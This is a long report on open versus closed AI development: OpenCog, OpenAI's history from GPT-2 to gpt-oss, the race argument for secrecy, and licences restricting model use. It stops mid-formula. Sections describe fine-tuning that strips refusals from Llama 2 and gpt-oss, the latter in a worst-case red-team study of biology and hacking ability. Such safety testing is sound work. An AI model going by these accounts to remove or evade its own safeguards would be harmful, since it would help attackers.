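If p is one in a thousand, the risk of a disaster is about 0.5% a year with five groups, and a disaster is almost certain with ten thousand. The numbers are invented and the groups would not be fully independent, but one developer's caution hardly changes the risk when there are ten thousand groups. The formula also assumes that nobody can stop a disaster once it starts, which defenders of openness dispute.

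Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the best-known version of this argument. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped found OpenCog but later came to prefer closed development, as Goertzel and Pitt report. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world with AGI about two years after the first can, because chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. The leading group has only that interval to make its system safe and deal with the others. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, he lists closed research and strong security among what a responsible project would need. Publishing the code of a working AGI would shorten the interval to the time needed to download it, at least for anyone with enough chips.

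Goertzel and Pitt's doubts about secrecy are the best answer to this. Keeping the code closed helps only if the people who hold it are careful and remain in charge, and the race to build AGI first does not select for careful people. Yudkowsky himself thinks nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. If so, a closed laboratory could cause the same disaster alone. Goertzel goes further in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, where he predicts that a single faction will almost certainly capture any AGI that can be captured. These are good reasons to distrust a closed laboratory, but they do not show that ten thousand unsupervised copies would be safer. A government can at least inspect one laboratory or shut it down.

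AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) applies the argument to published weights. Fine-tuning away the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200, and someone would do the same to an AGI, if only out of curiosity. The result would be an unscrupulous expert in viruses, weapons and software, able to rent servers, earn money and run more copies of itself. The essay compares it to the cane toad, an invasive species that nobody can now remove from Australia. Defenders would have the AGI too, but the United States and its allies already employ excellent physicists and virologists, so they would gain less from it than a terrorist group with none.

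Scott Alexander replies in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the closed ones turn out to be safe and the open ones dangerous, people will have six months' warning and stronger systems on their side. Criminals would probably cause small disasters before large ones, and governments that ignore warnings tend to react fiercely to an actual attack. Alexander concedes that there might be no small attack before a huge one, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, which starts from a strong presumption in favour of openness, adds that human bodies remain vulnerable however well people defend their infrastructure.

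A six-month lead is useful for patching software but short for making vaccines. That lead also depends on the closed laboratories staying ahead, which they do partly by spending more on computing. Alexander notes that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had one to run a leading laboratory. OpenCog and Monty are attempts to build the kind of AI he worried about.

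Brooks (2025) points out in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that people who depend on closed models cannot properly inspect, adapt or control them, a condition he calls "digital feudalism". This problem tends to be missing from these arguments. It is a serious objection to keeping every capable model closed, but a weaker one to withholding a model that could kill a great many people.

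### Why the open code has been harmless

OpenCog never had a training run like GLM-5's, and its old AtomSpace ran mostly on single machines, so its small scale may partly explain its weakness. Hyperon's designers evidently think so, since they built MORK to handle far more data. But OpenCog's maintainers abandoned the main reasoning and learning components as unworkable, and Goertzel's account of the long adjustment each part needs suggests that nobody yet knows how to make them work together. Developers of language models know how to turn more data and chips into more ability, but nobody has shown how to do this with OpenCog or Monty, so a billion dollars of chips would have no obvious use in either project.

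Both scale and ideas are missing, and the ideas look like the larger gap. In spring 2026 Goertzel argued that the returns from scaling up language models had flattened and that human-level AGI, perhaps 12 to 18 months away, needed a different design. GPT-6 Astra came out a few months later. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived. Whether or not Astra is AGI, it came from a closed company with enormous computing power, which neither open project has.

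OpenCog's code has been public for eighteen years without causing harm, but this is poor evidence that publishing AGI code is safe, because nobody has yet tested what happens when such code works.

Simon (2020), in *Why the future of AI is open source*, uses the human genome to estimate how small a working program might be. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, and perhaps a tenth of it defines the brain, so 75 megabytes might describe the mind of a newborn. The estimate is shaky because genes guide the growth of a brain inside a body that already has a great deal of machinery, and a newborn needs years of experience to become capable. A short program can also need a lot of computing power. Simon puts the neocortex at 16 billion neurons, and simulating them all could require a supercomputer.

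If Simon were right, though, and an ordinary computer could run and teach the program, publishing the code would also publish the capability. At 75 megabytes, the program would be about 10,000 times smaller than GLM-5. Its source code would fill some 15,000 printed pages, about two and a half times as many as volunteers scanned for PGP, and American courts would be more likely to treat it as speech than they would a file of weights. Clay counts Monty's low computing needs as a benefit because they let more people take part, but they would also make controls on chips ineffective.

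A project that works in public would also have no point at which to decide whether to release its program. A company finishes a model, tests it and then chooses whether to publish it. OpenCog and Monty publish as they go, so a change that made the program dangerous could be online before anyone had tested it. Neither Clay nor Goertzel and Pitt name a point at which the project would stop publishing. Goertzel now plans a foundation with "irrevocable governance" over Hyperon's code to keep any single party from taking control of it. If the foundation's rules also required the code to stay open, it could not hold back a dangerous version even if its researchers wanted to.

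Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, told Canadian members of parliament that developers should open every model they can that doesn't carry such risks, according to openparliament.ca. To follow that advice, the two projects would have to test each major advance in private before adding it to their public code. That would be a small burden at present, since Monty's tests would mostly confirm that it can recognise simple objects such as a mug.

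## OpenAI: from a promise of openness to closed models and back to open weights

Unlike the OpenCog and Monty teams, OpenAI's founders expected to stop publishing eventually, but they did not say so publicly. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). On 11 December 2015 the two men and several researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory.

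OpenAI (2015) gave two reasons for openness in its founding statement. It argued that a laboratory that did not have to earn a return could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents. Its backers committed $1 billion. Musk, whom Bostrom quotes, argued that if everyone had AI powers, no small group could have an AI superpower.

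The statement encouraged publication without requiring it, and copies of it differ on one important word. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day, reproduces a version in which AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely".

Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's laboratory DeepMind, e-mailed Musk an essay by Scott Alexander and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. In the essay's scenario, an AI improves itself very quickly and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, argued that publishing everything would then help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He wrote that it would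 "make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI need not share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

The e-mail shows that OpenAI had a safety argument for closing its work years before it had a product. But researchers who joined because of the public statement did not know that the people who wrote it already planned to share less.

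### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom circulated the first version of his paper on openness in 2016. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He hardly considered trained weights, which were then cheap to reproduce.

He found openness beneficial in the short term. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so sharing spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. But the gain would be small, because most AI research was already public.

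Over a few years, a law or professional norm that made every developer share its discoveries might reduce research spending and so slow progress. A slight slowdown could be worth accepting because everyone would get existing technology cheaply, but a large one would do society more harm than good. A single laboratory that shares voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2015, leaves other companies' incentives mostly intact, so it probably speeds progress. Bostrom found an exception, however, in an economic model where philanthropic research crowds out so much commercial research that growth falls.

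His long-term analysis concerns AI at or above human level. Developers must make such a system do what they intend, and people must ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. Openness makes the first task harder by narrowing the gap between competitors. If all of them have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in chips and data. Suppose that the leader is L months ahead of the nearest rival willing to skip safety work, and that the necessary work takes S months and cannot start until the system is nearly finished. The leader can do the work and still finish first only if

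S < L

In Bostrom's example, S is six months. Publishing the code reduces L. It also brings in more competitors, which raises the risk from the most reckless of them. Competition also discourages safeguards that make a system less effective. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead could use it without being overtaken.

Bostrom weighs this against the benefit Musk had in mind, a lower chance that a small group captures the gains from AI. He thinks this benefit matters, but doubts that having many powerful AIs would keep people safe. In some fields attack may be much easier than defence, and AIs built from the same public code may all have the same flaw. Sharing algorithms also makes access to chips matter more, and people who are already rich can buy the most chips.

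The case for sharing safety methods is stronger because they help every competitor become safer without making anyone much faster. Outsiders are especially useful here because developers may get no warning that they have overrated a system's safety, whereas they soon discover that they have overrated its abilities when it fails at a task. Openness about goals can also ease the race, since rivals who trust the leader to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners to overtake it.

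Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested a similar division of the code itself. Developers could publish the part that defines an AGI's goals, so that the public could check them, and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them. This suits a system with an explicit goal better than a language model, whose first training goal is to predict the next token. The public could learn very little from that goal about how the finished model will treat people.

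The argument in Bostrom's paper also applies to the plan in Sutskever's e-mail, which the paper does not mention. A project loses little by being open early, because anything published long before AGI would have spread anyway. It could therefore start open and close later, but a project that keeps the option of closing has not credibly committed itself to sharing AGI. OpenAI could use its openness to recruit people at little long-term risk, but that openness did not guarantee that it would share AGI with the public.

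### How much of a lead secrecy buys

The race argument depends on secrecy preserving a lead. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining how it had trained the model, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1. Knowing that such a model was possible and seeing what it did was apparently enough for DeepSeek to build one. What happened next fits Bostrom's argument better, because DeepSeek published its training method and in June 2025 Mistral released a reasoning model that built on it.

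Shared science has not produced the large crowd of competitors that Bostrom worried about. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, but chips have stayed so expensive that at most a few dozen organisations can afford to train a leading model.

A leader that published the weights of its best model would lose its margin at once, because every rival with enough chips would have an equal system. A follower that publishes a weaker model helps other followers but does not directly reduce the leader's margin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. That would leave barely enough time for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. The leader's nearest closed rival is often closer behind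 than the open models are, so the tightest competition is between companies that keep their weights secret.

Openness explains only part of that competition. Altman wanted OpenAI to reach AGI before Google did, so the laboratory would have added a competitor even if it had never published any code. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded another competitor, Anthropic. Bostrom had listed staff movement as a way for ideas to spread. The race argument is therefore a good reason for a leader not to publish its best methods and models, but a weaker reason for everyone to keep everything closed. It also assumes that the leader would spend its extra months on safety, which a company with impatient investors may not do.

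### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI first withheld a language model, GPT-2, on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

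The decision was unpopular with language researchers. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that many of them thought the model was nothing special and suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that people now relied on social media for the truth.

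OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, so it could look for harm before releasing each larger version. The February version had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI recorded that by May the developers of Grover, a similar model, had also held back its larger versions, and Hugging Face had decided not to release a large model of its own.

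By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which is too unreliable for a website that checks millions of messages. If one message in a hundred were machine-written, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time on both human and machine text would raise about five false alarms for every correct one.

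These findings supported the final release, but OpenAI could monitor only public forums and what its partners told it. It could not see what anyone did with a downloaded copy, so a careful spammer would have left little trace. A developer can halt a staged release before the next step, but it cannot recall the models it has already released.

Other people could also build the full model themselves. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of GPT-2's full size and would publish it, but he changed his mind after discussions with OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released one on 22 August, six months after OpenAI first withheld the full GPT-2. They had collected text similar to GPT-2's training data, adapted Grover's public code and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from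 Google. Their model, OpenGPT-2, performed about as well as the original.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It finished the staged release anyway, to give later developers a complete example. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so it was a low-risk way to test staged release. The test showed that several laboratories could cooperate for a few months, but also that two capable people who disagreed with the arrangement were enough to make it fail.

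### Hosted access and EleutherAI

According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders concluded in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Despite the $1 billion announcement, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023, according to Michigan Public (2026).

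GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule of thumb used earlier puts its training at

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

about a twentieth of the figure for GLM-5, but enormous for its time. At two bytes per parameter the weights took up 350 gigabytes, so a user would have needed at least nine of Nvidia's newest chips to hold them. OpenAI published a detailed paper but kept the weights on its servers. In June it began selling access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs send text to the model and receive its answer.

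OpenAI said this arrangement would pay for research, give small companies access to a model too large for them to run themselves, and let OpenAI respond to misuse. In 2021 OpenAI found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game running on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. The game's maker added a filter at OpenAI's insistence. Nobody could have imposed such a filter on people running GPT-2 on their own computers. AI Dungeon players complained that the filter also blocked harmless text and that staff could now read their private stories.

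OpenAI's commercial reason for keeping its models closed had also grown stronger. In September 2020 Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, while everyone else had to use the API. Keeping the models closed now served both safety and profit, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the policy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld even the model's size and training data, citing both competition and safety. That month Sutskever told The Verge that the original policy of openness had been a mistake.

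Musk sued over the change. According to Michigan Public, his lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the founders' statements were a binding promise.

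In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord and wanted to build a public GPT-3. They assembled the Pile, 825 gibibytes of text, and published it along with their code. Their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, 6 billion that June (GPT-J) and 20 billion in February 2022 (GPT-NeoX). Google and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips. Researchers could study these models in ways that OpenAI's API did not allow, but the largest was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first freely downloadable model to match GPT-3's size.

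Outsiders took six months to match GPT-2 and 26 months to match GPT-3 in size alone. They had the published research in both cases, but copying GPT-3 cost far more. This supports the earlier point that withholding weights works better against people without money than against a rich laboratory, such as the one that matched o1 in four months.

Some of the harms OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 eventually followed from EleutherAI's work. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on an extremist message board and had bots post thousands of the model's messages there. In 2023 a seller on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a phishing tool reportedly based on GPT-J. The incidents were ugly but small, and they came three or four years after OpenAI's warning. OpenAI had identified real misuses but greatly overestimated how soon and how widely they would occur.

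### The return to open weights

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, its first open language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI had compressed most of the weights to about half a byte each, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence with a short usage policy, but did not publish the training data.

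The larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which would cost nearly $6 million at the October 2026 rent used earlier. In mathematics and programming, it came close to o4-mini, which OpenAI was then selling. Giving it away cost OpenAI less in lost sales than this suggests, since the company introduced the stronger GPT-5 two days later. Like Amazon, OpenAI could afford to release an open model because it earned its money elsewhere, in this case from better, closed models.

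### A test for the worst case

Before OpenAI released the larger gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers had usually judged the safety of open models by how often the models refused harmful requests. That is a poor test for open weights, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away.

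They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. At the same rental price, $1 million buys about 365,000 H100-hours, roughly a sixth of the original training run. They first trained the model not to refuse requests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no real loss of general ability. They then trained one version further in biology with a web browser, and another in security competitions with ordinary hacking tools, but released neither version.

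They compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Human or other yardstick | gpt-oss after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
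| Written questions on creating biological threats | Experts score about 20% | Above the experts; the released version scores about 0% because it refuses |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | A strong expert scores 63%, experts' agreed answers 80% | Between the two, within about a point of o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | The median expert scores 42% | Below the median expert |
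| Finding errors in 52 unpublished procedures | A strong expert scores 36.4% | Below the expert, but above the other open models |
| Professional-level hacking competitions | o3 | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Five simulated computer networks | A professional would probably solve them all | 0% without help, the same as o3 |

A "strong expert" here means someone at the 80th percentile of those tested. In the hacking competitions, a model passed a task if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded.

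The first row shows why the method was needed. A conventional safety test would have recorded almost no dangerous answers to those questions, although a competent attacker could get the model to outscore experts. The extra training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it mismanaged its time, handled tools badly or gave up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code at home could make that many attempts, but one breaking into a guarded network would probably be noticed well before then.

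SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological ability available in open models, without significantly advancing it. OpenAI's safety advisers decided that the retrained model fell short of "High" in both fields, and the company went ahead with the release.

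The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training but left the other open models as they were, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with Kimi or Qwen and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Their comparison with the danger level may instead have understated the risk, because better tools, more data or a better training method could have raised gpt-oss's scores. They also had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train it on. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack, and nobody measured whether a novice with the model could do more in a laboratory than a novice without it.

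OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One reviewer, the AI evaluation non-profit METR (2025), judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six of its most urgent requests, for example by adding training data on finding errors in procedures. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for what counted as "High" in biology, but it would not tell METR what they were and did not reveal the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below experts on some tests and above them on others, but not how close it came to the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it.

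METR's independence had limits. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve its report, and it removed a comparison with an early draft at the company's request. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also noted that the assumptions about the attacker left out a plausible route to harm, in which a well-funded biology company retrains the model for honest purposes and publishes the result, which anyone could then misuse.

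OpenAI's reliance on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing tools already allow, creates another problem. If every developer may publish a model up to d points more dangerous than the best open one, then after n releases the available danger can have risen by

n × d

Ten releases that each added 3 points would add 30 in total, though no single developer would have taken a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about such a series and argue that developers should also consider a model's absolute danger. Something similar happened during their work. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and they were strong enough in biology to make gpt-oss look like less of an advance. This made releasing gpt-oss easier to justify, although the model was no safer than before.

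A passing test result also goes out of date. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In August 2025, neither o3 nor gpt-oss could get through any of the simulated networks without help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one step above "High". With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

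OpenAI keeps Astra on its own servers, although in July 2026 it signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models. Publishing a weaker model while hosting the strongest is close to what Sutskever proposed in 2016. Hosting Astra lets OpenAI add safeguards or cut off a user, but OpenAI can't decide when someone else publishes an equivalent model. If open models stay six months to a year behind, an open equivalent could appear between March and September 2027.

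## BLOOM and Llama: licences that forbid harmful uses

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests or close accounts, so legal terms are the only control it has left. Some developers have therefore written licences that forbid named harms. The idea came from ordinary software. In 2019 the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License, which lets people use a program for anything except violating human rights. It fails the Open Source Definition, which doesn't allow a licence to restrict what a program is used for. Few large software projects adopted it, but AI developers took up the idea much more widely.

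### BLOOM's thirteen forbidden uses

BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BigScience (2022) released the code under Apache 2.0 but wrote a new licence for the weights, a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), whose restrictions cover only the model.

AboutCode's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* lists the forbidden uses in full. Users may not break the law, exploit minors, spread falsehoods or personal data to hurt people, harass or impersonate anyone, prey on vulnerable groups, or discriminate. They may not publish generated text without saying that a machine wrote it, or let the model make decisions on its own that damage someone's legal rights. They also may not use the model for medical advice, in policing or the courts, or in immigration or asylum cases.

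The list doesn't mention weapons, malware or pathogens. Using BLOOM to make one of these would normally break the licence only because it is already illegal. Later licence writers had similar priorities. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, support such licences and ran a website where developers could assemble one from standard clauses. In the 308 licences made there over 14 months, the clauses on death and bodily harm were the least popular, probably because few developers could imagine how a text generator might kill someone.

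The restrictions are meant to bind everyone who receives the model. Anyone who shares BLOOM, or a model made from it, must give the recipient a copy of the licence and write the same restrictions into their own terms. The recipient then has the same duty. Hosted access counts as sharing, and a model trained on BLOOM's outputs to imitate it counts as a derivative, so the terms cover both hosting and distillation. Copyleft works in a similar way, but the GPL requires people who share the software to share its source code, while BLOOM's licence bans certain uses and lets people keep their improvements secret. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, by the RAIL Initiative, which helped write the licence, acknowledges that restricting use is a meaningful difference from ordinary software licensing.

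BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it has no practical way to do this because a downloaded file doesn't send usage data to anyone.

### From a leak to the Llama licence

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. At first it offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, who had to agree not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download from one another's computers. Meta asked GitHub to remove a tool that downloaded the files, citing copyright, but the torrent kept working. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 fine-tuning it to follow instructions.

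People who downloaded the files from the torrent had not agreed to any licence terms. Meta might have had a contract claim against whoever leaked the files, but against everyone else it had little legal recourse besides copyright.

Meta released Llama 2 that July under a licence that let nearly everyone use it, including companies. The licence incorporated a policy that banned a range of uses, including violence, terrorism, child abuse, malware, fraud, disinformation, weapons, and military or nuclear applications. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission, which it could refuse for any reason. Companies that passed the limit later did not need permission, so the clause affected only a handful of very large companies. Another clause forbade using Llama's outputs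 to improve other language models.

Meta changed these terms several times:

- Llama 3 (April 2024) required products to display "Built with Meta Llama 3".
- Llama 3.1 (July 2024) let developers train other models on its outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.
- Llama 3.2 (September 2024) withheld the licence for its image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union. Llama 4 did the same in 2025.

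These changes concerned credit, competition and regulation more than harm. An important exception came in November 2024, when Meta let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama despite the policy's ban on military applications. Days earlier, it had emerged that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorised.

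### The MIT licence and Moonshot's terms

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which sets no limits on use, although the company's *GLM 5.3* page reports that the model scores more than twice as high as its predecessor on tests of exploiting software flaws. DeepSeek had earlier released V3, in December 2024, under a licence that banned military and other harmful uses, but it switched to the MIT licence with R1 a month later.

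Moonshot has added restrictions, but they concern money and attribution. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to the MIT licence. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the July 2026 licence for K3 goes further. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. BestHub reports that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model.

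The K3 clause gives Moonshot leverage in its revenue-sharing talks with the large cloud companies. It may already have affected prices. Soon after K3's release, Willison found seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price, whereas DeepInfra had undercut Moonshot on K2. A chip shortage could also explain the difference.

### Who can sue, and for what

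Only the developer can enforce a licence, because it is an arrangement between the developer and the user. A victim of misuse would normally have to sue under some other law. Meta has the lawyers to enforce its licence, but BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", more than a thousand people whose project has ended. It is unclear which of them would pay for a lawsuit.

Copyright would be the best basis for a claim because it binds even people who never accepted the licence, such as someone who got the weights from a torrent. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that American law probably gives no copyright in weights. The US Copyright Office protects only what a human author creates, and although engineers choose the training data and method, an algorithm sets the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures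 and methods of operation, and a set of weights is in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code, which courts protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that few people can read. Software translates object code from text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. A developer would also have trouble claiming the weights as a compilation of its training data. It seldom owns that data, and the claim would support the authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain their books. Copyright probably does protect the program that runs the model, but users can load the weights with a different program.

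The law was unsettled when Henderson and Lemley wrote, so their conclusion is a prediction. In the Open Source Initiative's *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*, a panel transcript, the lawyer Pamela Chestek also doubts that copyright covers a model's weights. Danish Contractor, who chaired the group behind RAIL licences, acknowledges there that the practice of licensing models assumes that it does. If Chestek is right, people need no permission to copy weights, and a developer gains nothing by threatening to withdraw that permission. The MIT licence's requirement to keep a notice would be equally weak, as would the GPL if applied to weights.

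Even if copyright protects the weights, a judge may not treat every breach of the licence as infringement. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit ruled that World of Warcraft players who broke the game's ban on automated play had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because the ban had too little to do with copying. A developer that sued someone for using a model to harass people could lose its copyright claim for the same reason.

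Contract law can help a developer enforce a licence if the user agreed to its terms. Meta requires people to click to accept its terms on its official download page, and most American courts enforce such agreements. But a contract binds only the people who made it, and others regularly repost models with the terms changed or missing. BLOOM's licence requires anyone who passes on the model to bind the recipient to the terms, but this stops working once someone leaves them out. The developer would also have to prove its own losses, which are hard to measure when the misuse harms someone else.

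Federal copyright law can also override a contract that restricts copying material copyright doesn't cover. Henderson and Lemley expect this to defeat many bans on building competing models. Bans on impersonation or malicious code are more likely to survive, since they protect people's privacy and safety more than the developer's control over copies.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that when a developer publishes a use policy beside a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, the licence often overrides the policy because it already grants broad rights without limits on use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, which makes the policy hard to enforce.

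According to Henderson and Lemley, as of 2025 no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms. They consider image generators the obvious test. The licence for Stable Diffusion forbids harassment, yet people have used the model widely to make fake sexual images of real people. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that made such images with modified open models. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it didn't depend on the licence.

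### Noticing a breach

A developer has to find out about a breach before suing over it. McDuff and colleagues explain that existing tools can scan public programs for use of a particular model, but are much worse at showing what people do with the model. Researchers are working on fingerprints that would identify a model and on hidden marks in its output. Small developers mostly depend on complaints to learn of breaches.

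One suspected breach came to light because the product was popular. In March 2026 the programming-tool company Cursor released its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor then confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor earned far more than $20 million a month, so the naming condition seemed to apply. But Dataconomy reports that Moonshot called the use part of an authorised partnership with the host Fireworks AI. A Cursor founder conceded that not crediting Kimi had been "a miss".

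A licence deters someone only if

d × s × F > G

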